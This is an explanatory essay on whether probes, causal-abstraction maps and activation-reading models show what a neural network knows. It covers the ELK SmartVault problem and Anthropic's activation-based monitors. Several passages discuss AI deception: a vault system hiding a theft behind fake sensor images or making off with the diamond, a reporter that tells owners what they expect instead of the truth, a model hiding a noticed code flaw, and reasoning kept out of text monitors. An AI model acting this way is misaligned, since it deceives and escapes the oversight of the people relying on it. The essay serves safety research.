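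Replacing information can provide better evidence of use than deleting it. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California in Claude's activations, Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the activations might have produced a wrong answer, but it would have been very unlikely to produce California's capital. The experiment shows that Claude used its representation of the state to determine which capital to name.

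### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had the same disagreement about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum is that if we can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information.

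A reasonable argument supports the dictum. If the brain stores information in a code, some part of it must be able to read that code. And if neurons read signals much as a linear decoder does, the brain could read in one step whatever such a decoder can. Some neuroscientists go further and define explicit representation as what a linear decoder can read.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear decoders are "informationally greedy": they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. They point out that in the visual system, most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study a decoder classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. Decoders can also miss information that is there. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain brain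 regions strongly represent the identity of a face, but a decoder could not find it in scans of the same regions.

A defender of the dictum could also require a link with behaviour. When people had to tell shapes apart, a decoder could identify the shape's category from activity in two brain areas. In one of them, it succeeded only on trials where the person answered correctly, which suggests that the person was using the information there. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but do not think it is enough, because an area may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. An experimenter can rule this out only by changing the activity in that area and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

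Some of these difficulties are specific to brains. A scanner averages over large numbers of neurons, whereas a probe reads a network's exact activations. But a probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use, as it did with BERT's phrase boundaries. Editing a network's activations is also much easier than editing a person's brain activity, so researchers who study language models have less reason to stop at decoding.

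### One mechanism behind many answers

A network that completes sentences about the sights of Paris and Berlin may have memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it may process them all with a single mechanism that connects the tower to Paris. Its answers are the same in both cases. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that only a network with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but less than explicit knowledge, such as a statement that a program looks up in its database.

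Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, a single mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning, and those inputs must have some physical property in common that triggers the mechanism. He thought that neural networks failed the third condition. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is always present. Budding (2025) answers in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models represent similar inputs with similar lists of numbers, and this may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

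An experimenter can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening. Changing a shared mechanism should alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised sentence should alter only one answer. Budding cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights to change individual facts, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to other wordings and left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. However, Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing weights elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

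An edit that changes the model's answer for every wording of a question may not show that the model had a shared mechanism for those answers. If the edit makes the word "Eiffel" strongly suggest Rome, it could change every answer even if the model had originally memorised each sentence separately. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the mechanism in the unedited model and show that it already produced the answers to all the wordings.

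Some philosophers also deny that tacit knowledge is knowledge. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar without the concepts needed to state it, and usually without being aware of it. Budding leaves this dispute aside and uses the term for the causal structure that explains a model's answers.

### Four standards for belief

Showing that a network uses a feature doesn't establish what the feature represents. For example, a model might answer questions by relying on a feature that tracks what most people say, which is often true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal feature should meet to count as the model's belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A feature can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

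Researchers look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. We can ask a person for the probability x that a claim is true, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who wants the most money on average does best by giving their honest probability. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect and change everything inside it, which they can't do with a person.

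The standard of use requires the feature to help determine the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. The model might cite legitimate qualifications for every recommendation while a feature that tracks race or gender influences the decision. To find out, the employer would need to know which features the model relies on.

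Accuracy means that what we decode from the feature should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but these are harder to test for and do less to explain a model's success. Accuracy can't identify beliefs by itself, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where a feature that tracks "true" and one that tracks "true and easy to check online" would give the same answers. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work, a probe's accuracy fell from more than 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

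Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should fit together. If a model is confident that Paris is in France, it should be equally confident that "Paris is not in France" is false, and rewording a sentence should not change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the model's confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 100%. But many features other than belief are also coherent, such as what most Westerners think.

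Uniformity requires the same decoder to work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It fits least well with the idea that knowledge is information in use. A network might mark true statements about cities with one feature and true statements about numbers with another, and use both to answer questions. By Christiano's test it could know facts of both kinds, but it would do badly on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept such results because they want a notion of belief that people can measure and use to make predictions, and that also describes how the model works.

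### A burglary that the system ignores

The main objection to the use account comes from Demski's case of malign negligence, in which a system represents a theft but ignores it because the theft doesn't affect its reward. If the system would behave exactly the same with the diamond still in place, then by Christiano's test it doesn't know about the theft. But the owners want this information even if the system has no use for it.

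One reply is that prediction also counts as behaviour. The part of the system that chooses actions may ignore the theft while the predictor uses it to forecast what the camera will show when the fake screen tears. The predictor would then know about the theft. But this doesn't help if the theft never affects anything the system predicts. Training wouldn't reward such a system for working out what had happened, though the system might represent the theft anyway, as Ravichander's networks represented the useless letter c.

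Another reply is that the use account covers the cases that matter most. Demski finds it more worrying when a system exploits hidden knowledge than when it neglects it. The SmartVault might, for example, launch itself into space with the diamond while the sensors and the view from outside showed nothing unusual. A system can't carry out such a plan without acting on facts its owners don't have, so the use account counts it as knowing them. This doesn't settle whether a simple decoder could read those facts. Demski's point is a reason to worry first about knowledge that a system uses, but it doesn't show that information a system ignores isn't knowledge.

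Christiano and colleagues never claimed that the seven criteria were necessary, so we could change them to get a better answer. We could keep the requirement that a feature generally lowers the loss by tracking the diamond, and drop the requirement that it help on the present input. A system that relies on this feature in ordinary burglaries would then know about the burglary it ignores, provided that the feature registers that theft too. Similarly, a guard who watches a theft and does nothing still knows about it, because the guard could describe it to the police. But researchers would have to establish what the feature does in other situations, and decide which of those situations are similar enough to count.

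## Does the decoder find the answer or supply it?

Researchers need a decoder to apply any account of knowledge based on a network's internal states, but a decoder can give right answers even when the network contributes little or nothing to them. Treating every accurate decoder as proof that a network knows something would therefore credit networks with far too much knowledge.

A decoder for the SmartVault could produce correct answers without finding them in the model. It could answer "yes" every time and usually be right, because the diamond is nearly always on its pedestal. It could recognise one particular night and give a stored answer, or memorise the labels of all its training examples. It could also treat the activations as a garbled copy of the camera footage and infer what happened to the diamond itself.

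The constant answer is the easiest of these tricks to exclude. V-information measures only how much a decoder improves on the best constant guess, and L-knowledge rules out any program that ever reports success with a wrong answer.

### How cheap is it to recognise one night?

A program that answers in only one situation can satisfy the definition of L-knowledge, but whether this matters depends on how many resources the program requires.

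Suppose the vault has 20 binary details, which makes about a million possible nights, each with its own execution trace. A program can compute a random-looking 30-bit fingerprint of the trace and compare it with one stored fingerprint. The chance that at least one other night has the same fingerprint is about one in a thousand. If the instructions take 40 bits, the stored fingerprint takes 30, and a running time of 2¹⁵ steps adds 15, the total is 85, which is within a budget of 100. If the fingerprints match, one version of the program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so one of them must be right. The predictor therefore L-knows the answer to every yes-or-no question about that night, even one it has done nothing to answer, such as whether the police will catch the robber.

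With 1,000 details instead of 20, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible nights, and a fingerprint would need about 1,000 bits to pick out one. The trick therefore fails in a world with enough variety, except on nights that are easy to describe, such as a night when nothing happens.

A reader of Demski's proposal objected that at most about 2ᴸ variables in the universe could be L-known, because there are only 2ᴸ − 1 programs shorter than L bits. This limit holds only for variables that a program answers on every night, since each program produces one fixed pattern of answers and can match only one such variable. But a program that outputs "yes" on one night and nothing on the others is correct for every variable that is true on that night. With 1,000 possible nights, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes-or-no variables, and this one program is correct for half of them.

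The limit is a weak objection even where it holds. When L is 100, there are about 10³⁰ programs. They leave out nearly all possible patterns of answers over 1,000 nights, but nearly all of those are arbitrary lists that nobody would expect the predictor to know. Any finite system knows only finitely many things. The count also doesn't show whether a short program can read the diamond's location.

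The same reader raised a stronger concern, that no value of L may be suitable. A budget large enough to include real knowledge might already make every question trivial. In the small vault, reading a plain record of the diamond's location uses 50 units of the budget and the fingerprint trick uses 85, so only a budget between the two would separate knowledge from trickery. If reading the predictor's record needed 90 units, no budget could allow it and still rule out the trick.

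Demski's reply, that crediting the predictor with too much knowledge is harmless for safety, holds if the reporter is guaranteed to be right. But the "yes" program and the "no" program are equally simple, and the owners can't tell which is correct, so the existence of a correct one doesn't help them. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model noticed a flaw in some code and kept quiet about it, because crediting the model with too much knowledge would mean accusing it of hiding something it never worked out.

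### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers had a similar argument about what it takes to run a program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) trace the best-known versions to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. On a simple view, an object runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its successive states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any program, so Searle could say that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

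David Chalmers answered that a program also determines what would have happened if its input or state had been different. The program's states have parts, and each part affects the others in particular ways. A list of matches made up afterward captures none of this, so Chalmers required the object's parts to have the same causal relations as the program's parts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different answer, using the example of a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Someone could write a program that translates the movements of the water into good chess moves. Aaronson asks whether another program, using similar time and memory, could play equally well without any input from the waterfall. If so, the translation program is working out the moves without help from the waterfall.

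Aaronson's test applies to decoders. If a program of similar length and speed can find the answer equally well from the raw video and actions, a decoder's success in reading it from the trace is no evidence that the predictor computed it.

### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

A version of the argument from mathematical logic applies to the reporter itself. Suppose training is guaranteed to produce an honest reporter. This reporter has a dictionary that connects each word in a question to something in the predictor, and it always reports what is true of the predictor's state according to that dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary until the reporter agrees with the human teacher. But nothing forces the dictionary to connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. If it connects the word to the representation of a diamond's image on the screen, the reporter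 will say "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there after a theft concealed by a perfect fake, and that answer will be true according to its dictionary.

Logicians call such a dictionary an interpretation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under at least one interpretation. A teacher whose statements are false but consistent with each other can therefore be right under some interpretation, if the predictor has enough parts to build it from. Bigger predictors are more likely to have enough parts.

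More training examples or a penalty for complexity would eliminate many strange dictionaries. But a reporter could predict what the teacher would say and then construct a dictionary that gives that answer. More examples wouldn't eliminate this procedure, because it works on new questions too. One proposed remedy is to train the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who study what particular parts of a network do, and to follow each representation from the point in training when it first appears. This would at least make the reporter use information about the network's structure, but it would also learn the experts' mistakes.

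### Matching any network to any algorithm

Chalmers's requirement now has a counterpart in a standard test for neural networks, called causal abstraction. Take the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". An algorithm for this task could record whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two texts, one that repeats the first name and one that repeats the second. They use a reversible function, the alignment map, to convert the activations at one layer into new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. If the copied coordinates hold the algorithm's record, the network's answer should change just as the algorithm's would.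 Researchers usually find the map by training it to produce this result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
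- In every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. Each input leaves a distinct pattern, so a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's record. Some activations lead to each answer, so the map can then supply activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the activations it receives. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before any training, if we ignore the rounding of numbers.

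They then trained such maps on Pythia, a family of small language models, using sentences like the one about the mango. The maps passed the test 100% of the time on models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth condition. One model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. A complex map scored almost perfectly on this model at every stage, whereas a linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. Two smaller models never learned the task, but complex maps could still align them with the algorithm.

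Training may not find the map in practice, even though the theorem proves that it exists. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. One candidate algorithm copied the first object and did everything else at the end. None of the maps that Sutter and colleagues tried scored much above 50% for this algorithm. In the task with Juana and Kristi, maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names. Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem itself relies on extreme overfitting, in which the map has perfect information about every input.

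Geiger and colleagues see this failure on new inputs as the key to the problem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map exists, because the map lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every such claim explains the network's behaviour. We expect a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method to manage with arrows too. Likewise, a good account of a network should predict what it does with inputs that weren't used to build the map. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. The vault's owners can run this check only on scenes they understand, so they can't run it on the perfect fake.

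### What a linear limit does and does not prevent

The theorem no longer applies if the map must be linear. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own progress, as we would want from a tool that reads the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these too may have learned some of the task.

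*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for caution, showing that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like one feature. English verbs agree with the subject's number but not its gender, so "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". Suppose a network has an activation g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses g. Another activation, n, determines the verb. The network outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each.

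An experimenter now chooses the direction halfway between g and n, and replaces the man's position along it with the woman's. This position is proportional to g + n, which is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To raise the man's total by 2 without moving in any other direction, the replacement adds 1 to each activation, changing (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). Since n is now positive, the network writes "are". Gender affected this output only because the chosen direction combined it with n, so the experimenter is wrong to conclude that the network uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

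Sutter and colleagues found a false feature of this kind in a real Pythia model. It suggested that gender controls the number of an English verb, which is unlikely to mislead anyone, but they found another that looks plausible in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one. With a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues could copy the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81. The model seemed to store the carry in those activations. Yet when they deleted the two directions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, about the same as after deleting two random directions. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need those directions, though it may still have used them, because other parts of a network can sometimes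 compensate for a deletion.

Replacing activations is weaker evidence that the model uses a feature when researchers have trained the map to make the replacement work. Two other useful tests are deleting the same directions and checking where the activations lie before anyone changes them. When Sutter and colleagues studied ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With the false gender feature, male and female subjects both lay in the region that leaves the verb singular.

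### Random labels, untrained networks and plain text

Researchers can also measure how much a decoder achieves on its own. The random tags that Voita and Titov used to test for memorisation come from a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, selectivity for part-of-speech tagging was −2.6 points, so the probe's high accuracy on that task is weak evidence of what ELMo had computed.

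This control does not detect a decoder that calculates its answer from the input. A probe that reconstructed each word from the activations and counted its letters would predict word length well and random tags badly. It would therefore look highly selective, even if the network had never counted letters.

An untrained network of the same design is a better control for what the decoder itself supplies, because its activations can preserve the input although it has learned nothing. The probe with one hidden layer that read the Othello board did far worse on an untrained network, so it evidently relied on something the trained network had learned. The complex maps for Pythia scored just as well on random weights, so they fail this control. Even if a probe does clearly better on the trained network, that network may not have worked out the answer, because training can make the input easier to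 read in general.

The most direct control is Aaronson's test, which gives the decoder the input itself and nothing from the network. This test is especially important when the decoder is a language model, because it may already be able to produce the answer on its own.

### Language models that read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. In one of their examples, someone tells the original to behave like a pirate and then asks it what colour the sky is. Another model writes questions and answers about how the original will reply. The copy receives the original's activations from layer 15, inserted near the start of its own computation, along with one of these questions, such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate".

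Pan and colleagues realised that the decoder could answer just by reading the pirate instruction from the activations, so they sometimes supplied only the activations for the question about the sky, which still carry some trace of the instruction. After training on 16,732 examples, the decoder could also answer factual questions, such as which sport a named athlete plays. On tasks like this, it beat linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points.

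But a decoder that can tell from the activations that the text mentions LeBron James may already know that he plays basketball. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations. They compared it with Pan's method and with Patchscopes, an older method that inserts the activations for one token into a copy with no special training. These are the average scores on six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports:

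| What the decoder receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One token's activations (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All the activations from a layer (Pan's method) | 64% | 61% |
| Only the text | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had another model answer from the reconstruction. This approach matched Pan's method on currencies, with 79% of answers correct, but did worse on athletes' sports. These results show that the questions are a poor test, because a decoder can answer them without learning anything from the network except what the text was about. They don't show that the decoders worked this way.

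To find out, Li and colleagues tested decoders on facts that only the model had been trained on. They invented people, with home countries and favourite foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. Decoders that had not seen the biographies got every question wrong. This may be because the activations didn't contain the answers, since the model may not have retrieved a person's favourite food when it only read their name. In a larger version of the test, a linear probe trained on the activations found the right answer only 18 to 38% of the time, even though there were at most ten options.

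Li and colleagues' other tests are harder to explain away. In one, the people had realistic names, and the researchers shuffled the biographical details so that they no longer fitted the backgrounds the names suggested. After a model learned the shuffled details, the decoders read its activations. The decoders' answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the model had learned.

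In another experiment, the decoder had learned about the invented people but the model had not, so the decoder could not have found the answers in the model. Averaged over six attributes, Pan's method still gave the right answer 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%. When the model had learned about the people too, the averages were 24% and 35%. Some of the right answers must be lucky guesses, because there were few options and Patchscopes gets several attempts. Still, whether the model knew the answer apparently made no difference, as we would expect if the decoders were reporting their own knowledge. The models had only about 8 billion weights, and larger ones might do better.

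Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders partly guard against invented details, because such a detail earns a reward only if it helps a second model rebuild the activations. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description that merely repeats the input could also help rebuild the activations.

The model that writes the descriptions is a copy of the one it describes, so its own knowledge is less of a problem for standing facts. If the copy knows something about France, the original probably knows it too. But their shared knowledge doesn't establish what the original was thinking about when it read a particular text. For claims about such thoughts, such as the claim that Claude believed someone was testing it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for confirmation from other methods, including changes to the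 prompt.

Anthropic has nevertheless come to depend more on reading activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on December 3, Lindsey (2026) says that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

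## Can a network know something that no simple decoder can read?

A strict limit on a decoder's length and running time excludes decoders that compute the answer themselves, but it may also exclude one that reports what the predictor knows. The owners of the SmartVault could then wrongly conclude that the predictor did not know where the diamond was, because the program that reads the location from the predictor exceeded the limit. They could make the same mistake if a short, fast program existed but nobody could find it.

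### Length, running time and the cost of finding

Making a decoder shorter often makes it slower. For example, a program that contains an encryption key is longer but faster than one that has to search for the key. Even a decoder that is both short and fast can be hard to find. The combination of a lock with ten dials is ten digits long and takes seconds to enter, but a thief who tries one combination a second may need more than 300 years to find it.

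L-knowledge depends only on the decoding program's length and running time. Their sum also indicates how long Levin's search would take to find the program, but with a budget of 100 that could be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. So a fact can be L-known even if nobody will ever find the program that reads it. A linear probe with 4,096 multipliers is far too long for that budget, yet takes very little work to find, because gradient descent uses labelled examples to compute which way to adjust every multiplier.

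### A world of cells and a theory of objects

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show how an honest decoder could be the longer one. The game, devised by the mathematician John Conway, simulates a world made of a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor represents this world cell by cell. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with what the observers have seen, and uses the rest to forecast what the observers will see next.

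The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts with a theory of objects. In this theory, an object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, while an object of type E has size 13 and moves horizontally or vertically. They call a region "active" if it grows and shrinks at random, and they know that active regions emit an E on about 0.1% of steps.

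Suppose they ask whether there is an E at a certain place and time. The direct translator has stored the arrangement of cells that makes up an E, and it adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that arrangement appears at that place and time. The human simulator works out which counts people would see, applies their theory of objects and reports what they would conclude, so it doesn't need to store any arrangements of cells.

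Suppose that the objects are much larger. A picture of an object that fills a 10-by-10 square takes up to 100 bits, while a 1,000-by-1,000 square takes up to a million. The theory of objects hardly grows, because the object's size takes about 20 bits to write down instead of 7, and "moves diagonally" stays the same length. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator becomes longer than the human simulator. It may also become slower, because it has to check every cell of the pattern, while people would observe larger objects in less detail. Christiano and colleagues say only that this is possible, but one possible case is enough to rule out a method that is supposed to work for every predictor.

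If developers trained a reporter on checkable scenes and chose the simplest one that fitted, they would get the human simulator, unless the predictor was small. With a small predictor, the translator can be simpler, because it needs only the concept of a diamond to answer questions about diamonds, while a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. But that human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated the translation can become.

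Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about favoring faster reporters. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about the scene, while the human simulator has to draw its own conclusion from the video. This helps only if the training scenes require difficult reasoning that the translator can skip. An encrypted message in the scene would be difficult, but probably neither reporter could decode it. It remains an open question whether someone could assemble a set of scenes in which answering honestly is the fastest policy.

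### Does the honest decoder need the picture?

A program could find an E without containing a million-bit picture of one. It would contain the rules of the grid and people's description of how an E behaves. It would start the grid at random many times, run the rules, and look for something that fits the description. Active regions produce Es often enough that it would eventually find one. Such a program is a short description of a large pattern, which the argument from length assumes cannot exist.

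Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar way to shorten a decoder for real diamonds. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, the decoder could specify that diamond is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, then look for whatever in the predictor fits, instead of listing the arrangements of quarks that count as diamond. But a function that predicts what people will call a diamond may also fit, and nobody knows how to write a description that always excludes it. The search also takes far longer than looking at a stored picture, so the decoder is shorter but slower.

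If the translator does need the picture, L-knowledge with a budget of 100 implies that the predictor doesn't know there is an E in front of it, although it tracks every cell of the E. That seems too strict. One reply is that the million bits define what people mean by "E" and contain no information about this particular scene, so we could give the decoder a dictionary and count only the rest of its length. But somebody then has to check the dictionary. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of a network's internals, a reporter can easily create the structure that researchers hope to find. The danger is greatest when that function is more complex than the predictor itself. A million-bit dictionary has room for a human simulator, so relaxing the limit in this way would admit dishonest decoders as well as honest ones.

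Real predictors probably don't simulate the world atom by atom, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect them to. They worry more about networks whose internals are messy and have no short explanation in any terms, rather than being more detailed or more abstract than human concepts.

### Comparing the decoder with the predictor

Demski argued that if the honest translation can be arbitrarily complex, no training method can be sure of finding it. Christiano replied that the translation can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but perhaps not in comparison with the predictor. If the predictor knows X only when it uses X to lower its loss, there is some hope that

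complexity of the honest reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses X + a term for the human's concepts.

At worst, the reporter could contain its own copy of the relevant part of the predictor and then translate the result into human terms. Developers with the resources to train the predictor would then probably have enough to train the two together. Christiano hoped this was true but did not prove it.

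A later contributor to the same online forum objected that the limit holds only for a narrow version of the problem. Suppose the predictor represents the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls but never compares them. To tell the owners whether the diamond is inside the vault, the reporter has to make the comparison itself. That is easy, but other questions could require arbitrarily long calculations, and people could ask any number of them. A reporter that could only repeat what the predictor had already computed might be useless.

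The example of the walls doesn't refute Christiano, because comparing the two positions is part of what people mean by "inside", and the formula has a term for human concepts. The objection is stronger for a question such as how a roomful of dominoes will fall, if the predictor has represented only how they stand, because neither the predictor nor human concepts supply that calculation. But on Christiano's account, the predictor doesn't know the answer, so an honest reporter doesn't have to give it. The objection therefore shows that the limit covers only facts that the predictor uses, while the owners may also want to know about a theft that makes no difference to any forecast.

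The Game of Life is a harder test. The rules of the grid take only a few lines, and the people's theory fits in a small table. Yet the honest reporter may need a million-bit picture of how the objects in the theory correspond to cells in the grid, and neither the rules nor the theory contains that picture. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what such a correspondence should be, or even why we should expect one to exist.

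The limit may still hold for program length. If Es arise naturally from the rules, the program that searches for them needs only the rules and the people's description. If Es are common only because somebody keeps placing them on the grid, a predictor that contained only the rules would give them a very low probability. To forecast well, it would have to store the pattern in its assumptions about how the grid starts, and the reporter could copy it from there. Neither argument limits the running time, since the search could take very long.

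The forum objection also gave a more modest limit, which applies to one question at a time. It is calculated by splitting the question into simpler ones until the predictor already has the answers, then adding up the lengths and running times of the programs needed. Suppose that one 40-bit program reads the diamond's position in 1,024 steps, another of the same length and running time reads the positions of the walls, and a 30-bit program compares them in 1,024 more steps. Together they take 110 bits and 3,072 steps, so the limit is 110 + log₂ 3,072, or about 122. The diamond's position and the walls' positions each come to 50, so both are L-known with a budget of 100, but this calculation doesn't establish that the predictor knows whether the diamond is inside. The 122 is only an upper limit, because a cleverer program might get a lower total.

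An honest reporter of limited complexity exists for any finite list of questions that someone can split up in this way. This guarantee is weak, because knowing that such a reporter exists doesn't help the owners recognise it.

### Facts that a plan relies on

Even if some knowledge escapes every simple decoder, the owners might be safe if it were never knowledge that a system could use against them. Demski calls a system's ability to make plans that importantly rely on X planning-knowledge of X. If X were different, the system would act differently, presumably to achieve a similar end. For example, a system that meant to remove the diamond might use the north door when the guard was at the south door, and the south door when the guard was at the north. Demski's conjecture is that

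planning-knowledge of X ⇒ X is L-known for some fairly low L.

It is true in this example, because a short program can infer the guard's location from the door the system chooses. If it were true in general, a reporter that revealed everything L-known would reveal every fact that a harmful plan relied on. The reporter might still miss a theft that the system ignored.

A proof would have to turn any planner that relies on X into a short, fast decoder for X. The decoder could run the planner on many imagined scenes, some where X is true and some where it is false, and check which plans resemble the real one. If the trace includes the weights, the decoder can read the planner from the trace instead of containing it, and running the planner 100 times adds only about 7 to the base-2 logarithm of the running time. But to construct scenes in which X is true, the decoder needs a description of X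 in the planner's terms. In the Game of Life, that could again take a million-bit picture. Plans also depend on many things besides X, so similar plans may come from scenes that differ on X.

The conjecture also needs a definition of "fairly low". A budget as large as the planner itself would be billions or trillions of bits for a modern model. That would allow programs that recognise one particular situation and print a stored answer, making the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason. A planner may also act on a belief about the guard that is usually but not always right, so the conjecture is more plausible for the relaxed version of L-knowledge, which tolerates some errors.

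A counterexample would be a system whose actions succeed because they depend on X, together with a proof that no program within the budget can recover X from the trace. Researchers can rarely prove that no short, fast program exists for a task, so they usually have to assume that some other problem is hard.

### Information that outsiders cannot locate

Information can be hard to locate even if nobody has hidden it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge. Some of the 197 proposals it received would have let the reporter see only a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations. In reply, the center's *ELK prize results* describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position on the list depends on what the predictor noticed earlier, so nobody can say in advance which activations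 will hold the claim about the diamond. A linear probe would probably fail because it gives each activation a fixed multiplier. A fairly simple program that searched the list for claims about diamonds would succeed, provided it could interpret the language.

Scrambled information is a harder case, because a system can sometimes use it without unscrambling it, so the plain version may never appear in the trace. Cryptographers, for example, can calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Mike Winer explains in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that most cryptographers also believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that, roughly speaking, nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the finished code except how it behaves. Formally, it guarantees only that if two programs of the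 same size always behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one the rewritten code came from. If a network's weights were like this, studying them could be hopeless. The argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles networks this way.

The accounts of knowledge disagree about such a network. If it acts on the scrambled fact and does better as a result, Christiano's account implies that it knows the fact. Linear decoders would find nothing, so the V-information for them would be zero. Whether the fact is L-known depends on the budget. If a short secret is enough to unscramble the fact, then it is L-known under a budget with room for the secret, even though nobody can find the decoder. This is the least useful of the three results for someone who wants to know what the network is doing, because it implies that the network knows the fact but provides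 no way to read it.

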